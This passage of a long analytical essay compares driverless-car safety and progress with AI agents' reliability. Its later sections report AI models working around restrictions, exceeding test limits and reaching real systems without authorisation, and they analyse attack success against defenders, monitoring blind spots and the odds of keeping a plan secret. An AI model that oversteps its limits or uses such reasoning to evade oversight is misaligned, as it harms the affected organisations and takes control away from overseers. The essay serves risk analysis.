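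The much larger fall in serious crashes is indirect evidence that deaths have fallen as well. Much of what prevents serious injuries, such as braking earlier and keeping to the speed limit, also prevents deaths. Waymo's cars are therefore probably involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers on similar streets, but nobody can yet say how many fewer.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

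Waymo's results don't necessarily apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo.

No other American operator publishes enough mileage data to calculate a reliable crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found ten Zoox crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but at least nine happened with a driver in the car, so they provide very little evidence about driverless operation. Even the supervised crash rate is unknown without the mileage. It would be about two and a half times the human rate if Zoox drove one million miles over the same period, and a quarter of the human rate if it drove ten million.

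Average human drivers would have about 15 police-reported injury crashes in 10 million miles on the urban roads in the IIHS study. Tesla has announced 10 million autonomous miles, so a large improvement on the human rate would be detectable if Tesla published its driverless miles and injury crashes on the same basis as Waymo. That distance is far too short to judge serious crashes, because human drivers would be expected to have only about two.

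*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. The comparison can show that junction crashes make up a relatively small share of a company's crashes. It can't show how often the company crashes, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash became three times as common.

The Chinese services are even harder to judge. NHTSA's reporting order doesn't cover driving in China, and there seems to be no public record of crashes and miles for Baidu or Pony.ai that would support a similar comparison. Baidu's service is large enough that such a record would be informative if it were published.

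### Two meanings of "superhuman" driving

Calling a driverless car superhuman could mean that it crashes less often than the average human driver, as Waymo's cars almost certainly do on the city streets where they operate. It could also mean that the car handles every situation at least as well as a competent person would, which Waymo's cars clearly don't.

A fleet can easily be superhuman in only the first sense. Suppose one kind of situation causes 1% of human injury crashes, and Waymo's cars were ten times as likely as human drivers to crash in it. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have about 10 such crashes and Waymo's cars about 102. If Waymo kept its present advantage in all other situations, its overall injury rate would still be 72% below the human one. A breakdown by crash type would reveal this weakness only if the situation matched one of the types.

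Many mistakes don't cause a crash. The school bus fault caused no known collisions, so it didn't affect Waymo's crash statistics. Driving into closed freeway lanes didn't affect them either, partly because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Few sober drivers would follow a gap between cones into an active work zone and then speed up, but a fleet that sometimes does this can still have a low crash rate.

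The average is also a fairly low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, rested and attentive drivers presumably crash less often, but nobody records how many miles they drive, so there is no reliable crash rate for them. In Scanlon and colleagues' simulations, Waymo's software did only slightly better than a model of a constantly attentive driver. Waymo's advantage on real roads may therefore come much more from never being drunk or distracted than from handling difficult moments better than a careful person would.

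## Does driving count against simulation-led superhuman performance?

People who doubt that practice in simulation leads to superhuman performance can cite driving as a counterexample:

1. If practice in simulation were enough to make AI superhuman, it would have done so at any task that developers had simulated on a large scale.
2. Developers have simulated billions of miles of driving.
3. AI is not superhuman at driving, or became so only years late and only on some roads.
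4. Practice in simulation is therefore not enough.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs qualifying. The first doesn't account for how accurate the simulation is. The second is true, but until at least the early 2020s companies used those miles mostly to test software rather than train it. The third depends on what "superhuman" means, since Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but sometimes drive into closed lanes.

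### Three versions of the claim

Driving counts against the strongest claim, that simulation alone is enough for superhuman performance, because every existing driverless service also needed road experience, a restricted area and remote staff. A defender could narrow the claim to policies trained inside an accurate simulator. Driving has hardly tested that claim, since developers had no accurate simulator of other people and were slow to train policies in the simulators they had. But the narrower claim applies to far fewer tasks, because it excludes any task that depends on how people react until developers can simulate them well.

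A more modest version is that simulation helps, but skills transfer slowly to open environments, where nobody knows all the rules. This fits the record best, because simulation let engineers find and fix faults quickly, yet billions of simulated miles did not remove the need for years on the road. That doesn't prove it, since several other causes could have produced the same delay.

Waymo's crash record is good evidence against a third claim that sceptics of simulation sometimes make, that superhuman performance will stay confined to closed domains such as Go. One could object that maps, excluded roads and remote help make Waymo's streets partly closed. These do make the task easier, but Waymo still can't control what cyclists or drunk drivers do.

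Driving is not a counterexample to the original claim that AI surpasses people *first* in closed, simulable domains. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, more than four years before the public could ride in a driverless car.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow feedback

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driving to explain why AI spreads slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous. They compare the development of driverless cars to AlphaZero's self-play. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. AlphaZero's loop took hours, but driving took "over two decades", they write, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

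Two decades is too long for Google's project, which opened driverless rides to the public after 11 years, so that figure must include earlier research. AlphaZero still gained experience much faster. It went from 22 million to 44 million chess games in about four and a half hours, while Waymo's road mileage has doubled about every 20 months since 2018.

However, safety limits only the part of the loop that happens on the road. Waymo could always run more simulated miles, and if the software had learned as much from those as from real ones, caution on the road would have delayed Waymo only slightly. The explanation therefore works only for tasks that are hard to simulate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe driving as such a task, so they are in effect defending the modest version of the claim.

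They also predict that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They argue that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, which hardly matters in most work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the same work, Narayanan writes that "most tasks aren't like chess". Driving isn't much like chess either, but people have obvious weaknesses at it, such as slow reactions and wandering attention. How badly people do a task may matter as much as whether the task is closed.

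A reader can accept the account of driving in *AI as Normal Technology* without accepting its wider forecast. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, but argues that the paper understates AI's overall impact.

### Karpathy's analogy and Patel's replies

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that driving had given him many of his intuitions about AI. He said that some tasks have a very large gap between a demonstration and a product, especially when failure could do great harm. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986, but he considers self-driving unfinished because people still need a driving licence. He expects a similar gap in serious software engineering, where one mistake could leak the personal details of millions of people.

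Patel objected that if AI models already have the perception and common sense that took developers much of the decade to build, putting AI to work in a new field might be like taking an existing driverless car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. He also pointed out that a car has to react quickly, which limits the size of its model, and that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car.

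Karpathy conceded most of this. He said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He roughly agreed about model size, though he expected large-scale office work to face some limits on speed too. He remained doubtful about inherited common sense, and expected other fields to have their own versions of remote staff, insurance disputes and people putting cones on cars.

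Waymo's experience since then supports both of them. Waymo can sometimes open in a new city within months, much as Patel's comparison suggests. But its cars already had a broadly trained vision-language model when it recalled them over junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Easy copying makes a working system spread faster, but doesn't help developers get it working.

The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that driverless cars had spread slowly but called them an exponential "that hasn't hit you yet". Waymo's weekly rides had risen from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every six months, and he cited a projection of 1.5 million a week by the end of 2026. The actual number in November 2026 was probably between 550,000 and 700,000, which means rides had doubled about every 13 to 17 months since April 2025. That is still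 fast growth for a taxi company, but it shows the risk of extrapolating from eight months of faster growth.

### Robotaxis and general intelligence

Some sceptics use driving to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can, is not close. They reason that driving should require much less than general intelligence, because most adults can learn to do it. Well-funded companies have worked on driverless cars for over a decade and still haven't finished, so the sceptics conclude that AGI must be further away.

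The argument's weak step is assuming that AI will master tasks in order of how difficult people find them. By that reasoning, AI should have learned to drive long before it could beat a Go champion. Driving is easy for people partly because they have had 16 or more years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what others will do before their first lesson.

Driving also demands unusual reliability. An AI system that drafts contracts can be very useful even if one draft in 50 is bad, because a lawyer reads each draft before anyone signs it. No one can review a lane change that way before the car makes it. A system could therefore do a lot of office work and still be unfit to drive. Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on whether the definition includes physical tasks.

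The sceptics have a stronger case about forecasts. Executives gave confident dates for driverless cars and missed nearly all of them, and some of the same incentives, such as raising money, apply to forecasts about AGI. This is a reason to trust companies' dates less, but it doesn't give us a better estimate. Karpathy, who takes these difficulties more seriously than almost anyone, still put AGI only about a decade away.

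### Other reasons for the delay

Driverless cars could have been late even if simulation had worked perfectly, and the most convincing alternative explanation is that developers started too early. Google began in 2009, three years before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded most AI researchers to adopt neural networks. Tesla replaced hand-written rules with a single neural network for motorway driving only in late September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Much of the early work therefore went into methods that companies later abandoned.

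Small onboard computers are a second handicap. A data centre can take several seconds over a hard question, but a car has to answer in a fraction of a second using its onboard chip. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* reports Musk's December 2026 statement that a fault in Tesla's older chip cuts its memory bandwidth to an eighth of the newer one's. About four million cars have the older chip. This matters a lot for cars already sold, but less for what AI can do, because a developer could put a far more expensive computer into a few test cars. If those cars drove much better, the developer would have a strong reason to show them publicly.

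Cost limits how many cars a company runs. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo had so few cars because they were not yet economical, and *Big reduction in costs could see explosion of robot car services* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that costs are now falling, partly because of AI. Cost helps explain why Waymo has thousands of cars rather than hundreds of thousands, but not why a car it has already paid for drives between traffic cones.

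Technology seems to have held back driverless cars more than society has, though many people expected the reverse. Fortune (2017) published a forecast that "societal friction" would soon matter more than technology and would delay full autonomy by at least a decade. Its timing looks right so far, but the technology was still failing in 2026, so friction doesn't seem to be the main reason. Law does keep driverless taxis out of some places. Zvi names New York, and adds that Waymo's trips are slower because its cars must obey speed limits that human drivers on freeways ignore. But California legalised testing eight years before Waymo opened driverless rides to the public anywhere, and the state's two regulators have usually approved expansions within months of each other. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise give regulation a "small but helpful role".

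Liability and public tolerance are harder to separate from the technology. Zvi thinks Waymo has to be cautious because a single incident could derail its programme, which is plausible given that Cruise collapsed after one crash and its cover-up. People accept about 40,000 road deaths a year from human drivers, but would probably not accept the same rate from a company. This raises the standard the software has to meet, but it slows the software's improvement only by keeping cars off roads where they might have gathered useful data.

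### Starting again with today's methods

If Google had started in 2009 with the methods of 2026, it would probably have saved several years. Its engineers would not have needed to write separate programs to recognise cones, lorries and pedestrians. They could have trained a first driving policy by self-play in days, for a few thousand dollars, and used a world model to generate its camera images.

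Some of the time would have been much harder to save. Today's driving models were trained partly on recordings that fleets spent years collecting. Simulated drivers would still have been modelled on people who had never encountered a driverless car. The company would also have had to show that the car was safe, which takes a small test fleet many years of driving, however good its software is. It might have persuaded regulators with less driving, as Waymo did, by starting in easy suburbs and counting minor crashes.

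Waymo's current problems are the best evidence on this question because the company already has today's methods and a lot of data, yet its cars still entered closed freeway lanes in November 2026. Old methods can therefore explain much of the delay before 2020, but not all of the problems that remain.

### METR's comparison with software

Comparing rates of improvement avoids some of the argument about starting dates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon. This is the length of task the system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared Tesla's supervised driving system with AI on about eight other kinds of task. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to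 six months. Over five years, a 20-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 8, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by about 33,000.

For driving, METR counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between disengagements, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, with *k* hours between them on average, the chance of driving for *t* hours without one is *e*<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup>. Setting that to one half gives

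$$t=k\ln 2\approx 0.69k$$

In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the latest version of Tesla's self-driving software drove about 340 miles between critical disengagements. With half of those miles in cities, that is 8.5 hours of driving, which gives a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours. METR's horizons for software tasks were around 100 minutes at the time. Driving was ahead by this measure, but a taxi that needs rescuing on half of its six-hour shifts is useless without a driver, while a program that writes half of its code correctly can save an engineer a lot of work.

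The driving data came from a website where Tesla owners report their own trips through surveys and two apps. METR notes that owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well. City results are also much worse than the combined figure. In January 2025, Fortune reported 40 miles between critical interventions in cities, up from 21.

The 20-month figure leaves out Waymo, which METR thinks is probably far ahead of Tesla, because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell what that meant. The figure therefore describes only Tesla's supervised product and doesn't show the state of driverless cars in general.

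Driving also differed from the other domains in how performance was measured. All the other results came from benchmarks, which are easy to run and score and therefore easy to train on, whereas the driving took place on real roads. Software might have improved more slowly too if METR had measured it in ordinary use. A doubling in driving also means half as many failures per hour, while in software it means succeeding at longer and usually harder tasks. Even within software, doublings differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

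Tesla's rate has since improved. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, analysed the same website's data up to June 2026:

| Tesla software version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 |

Roth estimates a doubling time of just under a year, but gives the last row the most weight. That row appears to include a few early, unusually clean drives with version 14.1, which briefly pushed the city figure to 9,300 miles. Without that row, the distance grew about eightfold in three and a half to four years, doubling every 14 to 16 months. Most of the growth came in the last two versions, so no single rate describes it well.

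Roth also projects that Tesla will reach about 48,000 miles per critical disengagement around 2031, which he estimates was Waymo's level when it removed its test drivers. His range of 2030 to 2033 seems too narrow for a fit to six data points. Tesla already runs driverless taxis in small zones, without waiting for its average to reach that level. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* reports Tesla's claim of more than 25,000 miles between interventions in August 2026, 13 times Roth's figure. The two figures probably measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence of progress.

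Driving has improved more slowly than software on any reading of the data, but the gap is probably smaller than METR's first comparison suggested. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range of the test, which was unreliable above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) confirmed in November that abilities useful for AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

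### Which other tasks resemble driving

Driving combines several features that could each slow AI down, and few other tasks have all of them.

| Task | Mistakes are costly and hard to undo | People react to what the AI does | Success is hard to score | Each copy needs a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Caring for a patient at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running a bank's software | Yes | Sometimes, if attackers are involved | Partly | No |
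| Customer service | Rarely | Yes | Partly | No |
| Proving a theorem | No | No | No | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a medical failure much like those of open-loop driving tests. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate on hospital records but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The records contained the doctor's response to the illness, just as a recorded drive contains other people's responses to the original driver.

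Driving is only one case, and people discuss it partly because it was late. Tasks that AI mastered early or on time are rarely used as examples. AI can also be bad at a messy task without improving slowly at it. In METR's comparison, AI systems that operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in early 2025 than those for software and reasoning, but they were improving about as fast.

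A better way to learn from driving is to look for tasks that share just one of its features. Some tasks in METR's November 2026 tests were, like driving, hard to score automatically, but they put no one in danger and needed no vehicle. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, but they suggest that AI can lag on a task simply because it is hard to score automatically.

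## Would a harmful AI agent need a driverless car's reliability?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. Many kinds of harm require an agent to succeed much less often than a driverless taxi must. The slow progress of driverless cars therefore doesn't mean that agents are too unreliable to carry out a serious crime, even if AI can't be trusted to drive past a row of cones.

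### Who pays when an attempt fails

A taxi company is responsible for every trip. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so if 1% went wrong, it would have more than 5,000 failures a week. Its cars also have to deal with whatever appears on the route, even if only by stopping safely.

Somebody who uses an agent to commit fraud can pick easy targets, drop an attempt that is going badly, and leave other people to bear the losses. An agent pursuing a harmful goal of its own would be in much the same position until somebody noticed. Fraud may be profitable even if 19 attempts in 20 fail, so the agent may not need the reliability of a driverless taxi, which few people would use if it failed on one trip in 20.

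Declining hard cases can make a system much more reliable on the rest. In the discussion under Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents*, a reader suggested that existing image classifiers could read handwritten digits with six or seven nines of reliability if they could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%. Another reader doubted that neural networks can judge their own uncertainty that well, especially on harder tasks. Driverless cars already stop and request help in some situations, but a taxi that did so on most trips would be useless. By contrast, a fraudster can skip 99 of every 100 targets and lose little except time.

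Vance's essay contrasts tasks where average performance matters with tasks like driving, where worst-case performance matters. For a lot of deliberate harm, best-case performance matters instead.

### Many cheap attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attacker that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. More generally, an attacker with a success rate of *p* will probably succeed within about 3/*p* attempts, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule for road testing.

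The formula suits harm that takes few resources and can be repeated, such as fraudulent messages, but not a plan that uses up something scarce on each attempt. It can also be badly wrong if attempts aren't independent, as is often the case for AI agents. METR found that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would solve 98% of the tasks. With GPT-5's results, six attempts would solve at most about two thirds. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, much as Waymo's cars misread the same closure.

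Changing targets helps an attacker more than retrying does. Suppose an agent can never succeed against half of all targets and succeeds in 10% of attempts against the other half, for an average success rate of 5%. Sixty attempts on one randomly chosen target then have a slightly less than 50% chance of producing at least one success, while one attempt on each of 60 randomly chosen targets has a 95% chance. An attacker who will accept any victim therefore needs a much less capable agent than one who wants a particular victim.

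Defenders also learn from failed attacks. If each failure led them to make changes that cut the attacker's chance of success by a tenth, an attacker who started at 5% would have only about a 40% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts. Defenders can also use AI to improve their defences. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes work on applying advanced models to the government's own cyber defence. But the attacker may also learn from each failure, so it is hard to predict whether later attempts will be more or less likely to work.

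### The risk of getting caught

Attempts are not really cheap if failure can lead to capture. Let *d* be the probability that defenders catch the attacker after a failed attempt, and assume that capture ends the effort. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) it fails unnoticed, and the attacker is back at the start. The chance of eventual success, *S*, is therefore

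$$S=p+(1-p)(1-d)S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

For a success rate of 5%, this gives the attacker a 34% chance of succeeding before being caught if defenders catch one failure in ten, and 9.5% if they catch half. The attacker makes about seven attempts on average in the first case and two in the second, so rarely gets near 60.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance, with no risk of capture | Eventual success if *d* is 1% | If *d* is 10% | If *d* is 50% |
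|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 59 | 84% | 34% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 99% | 91% | 67% |

An attacker who rarely succeeds depends on defenders missing nearly every failed attempt. If 5% of attempts succeed, defenders need to catch only one failure in 19 to make capture as likely as success. Reliability therefore matters to an attacker, but how much is needed depends on the defenders, and where nobody is watching, very little is enough.

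The assumption that capture ends the effort may overstate or understate how much is lost. If a company closes a person's account, they can open another or switch to a model on their own computer. A model acting on a goal of its own could lose much more, since its developer might retrain or withdraw every copy after catching one.

### Plans with many steps

If a plan has 20 necessary steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan works 36% of the time. With 100 such steps, it works 0.6% of the time. To complete all 20 steps 95% of the time, an agent would need to succeed at each one about 99.7% of the time.

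This is the best argument that serious harm needs a reliable agent, but it assumes that one failed step ruins the plan. If the agent can retry each failed step once, and each retry has an independent 95% chance of success, the 20-step plan works 95% of the time instead of 36%. Human drivers also get much of their reliability from correcting mistakes before they matter. But each retry takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice the agent.

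METR distinguishes long tasks from repeated short ones. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. A long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Mass fraud is mostly like a short task repeated many times, while a long campaign against one well-defended organisation is more like a single long task. METR reports the length of task that models complete with 50% and 80% reliability, but not 99%, which would require testing on many more tasks, and very short ones. There is therefore little direct evidence about agents at high reliability, although METR expects the trend there to be similar.

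The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on such a chain, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to AISI, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and allowed no retries, an agent that succeeded at each step about 96% of the time would complete three attacks in ten. A driverless taxi that failed on seven trips in ten could not be put into service. But if the attempts were independent, an attacker who made nine would have a 96% chance of completing at least one attack.

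### AISI's Zero Energy tests

Low reliability may no longer be the right assumption for this kind of task. AISI later spent five months designing, building and securing a harder simulated network, Zero Energy. It had stronger security controls than the April network and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results that AISI published on 1 December 2026 for three OpenAI models:

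| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

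The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no defenders were trying to stop them. AISI had earlier noted that models also faced no penalty for triggering alerts in its simulated networks. In the terms used above, the tests measured *p* when *d* was zero.

Active defenders could make a large difference, even against a model that always succeeds when left alone. If they had a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, a 15.4-hour attack would have a 20% chance of finishing. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have a 57% chance. The 10% is invented, and the real figure can't be worked out from AISI's results.

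Tests on real software and hardware gave lower success rates. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding previously unknown flaws. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes success on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". More attempts might not have helped there, because repetition only helps if each attempt has some chance of success. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once, which is a sensible way to score an attacker but would be a strange way to score a driverless car.

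OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of concern about cyber attacks, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating. OpenAI's definition covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It doesn't include a success rate, which is reasonable if one success can do serious damage, but the rating therefore doesn't show how reliable a model is.

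### Unintended actions on real systems

The Zero Energy tests measured what models could do when told to attack, but models have also done things nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by American federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world effects. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic did not name the organisations, but it briefed the White House and notified each agency.

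More serious cases came from a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran with Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. At that rate, ten runs would have a 90% chance of producing at least one such incident.

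Anthropic has also investigated four other incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Anthropic reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

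Seven runs in 481 million would be a very low failure rate, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar. They are like miles driven on an empty freeway. The rate of 9 in 43 comes from a much harder situation, and neither figure measures how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary use.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of the four incidents. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved by permitted means, just as Waymo had not practised on a multi-lane roundabout before Austin. When Anthropic later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly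 stating that the environment was simulated.

These incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of secret plans. In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no cooperation between copies, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The incidents also show that the developer needs high reliability because, like a taxi operator, it has to answer for every run. If agents performed a billion tasks a year and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be 1,000 bad failures annually. Vance's essay raised the worry that engineering for reliability might produce systems that are almost always safe but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

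### Secrecy and single attempts

Some harmful plans would need something closer to a driver's reliability, especially if they had to stay secret for a long time. As in driving, a long run of good decisions doesn't make up for one disastrous mistake. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the plan, the chance that 1,000 actions all go unnoticed is only 37%. To have a 95% chance of keeping a plan secret through a million actions, an agent would have to give itself away no more than about once in 19.5 million actions, which is more than seven nines of reliability.

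This calculation also assumes that the chance of catching each action is independent of the others, but defenders may have a blind spot that hides many actions at once. Anthropic tested its monitoring on its own incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. However, one kind of after-the-fact monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one Anthropic considers most worrying.

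A plan that allows only one attempt can't benefit from repetition either. But it needs high reliability only if whoever attempts it has a lot to lose. Someone who weighs gains against losses would go ahead when

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

where *G* is what they gain from success and *L* what they lose from failure. If failure costs nine times as much as success is worth, they should wait for a 90% chance. If success is worth nine times what failure costs, 10% is enough. An agent that overestimated its own abilities might try at 1%. For everyone else, even a 10% chance of an irreversible disaster is far too high, so the fact that a careful agent would wait is only partly reassuring.

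Anthropic relies partly on the difficulty of acting secretly when it assesses its own models. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. It also acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, or might change suddenly as models grow.

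METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

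This is the best support for the view that current agents are too unreliable for the most ambitious kinds of harm. It is a judgement about misaligned models, so it is less reassuring about people who misuse a model for crimes that take few resources and can be repeated. It could also go out of date quickly, because limited capability protects people only until models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from the same company, succeeded in every run it finished.
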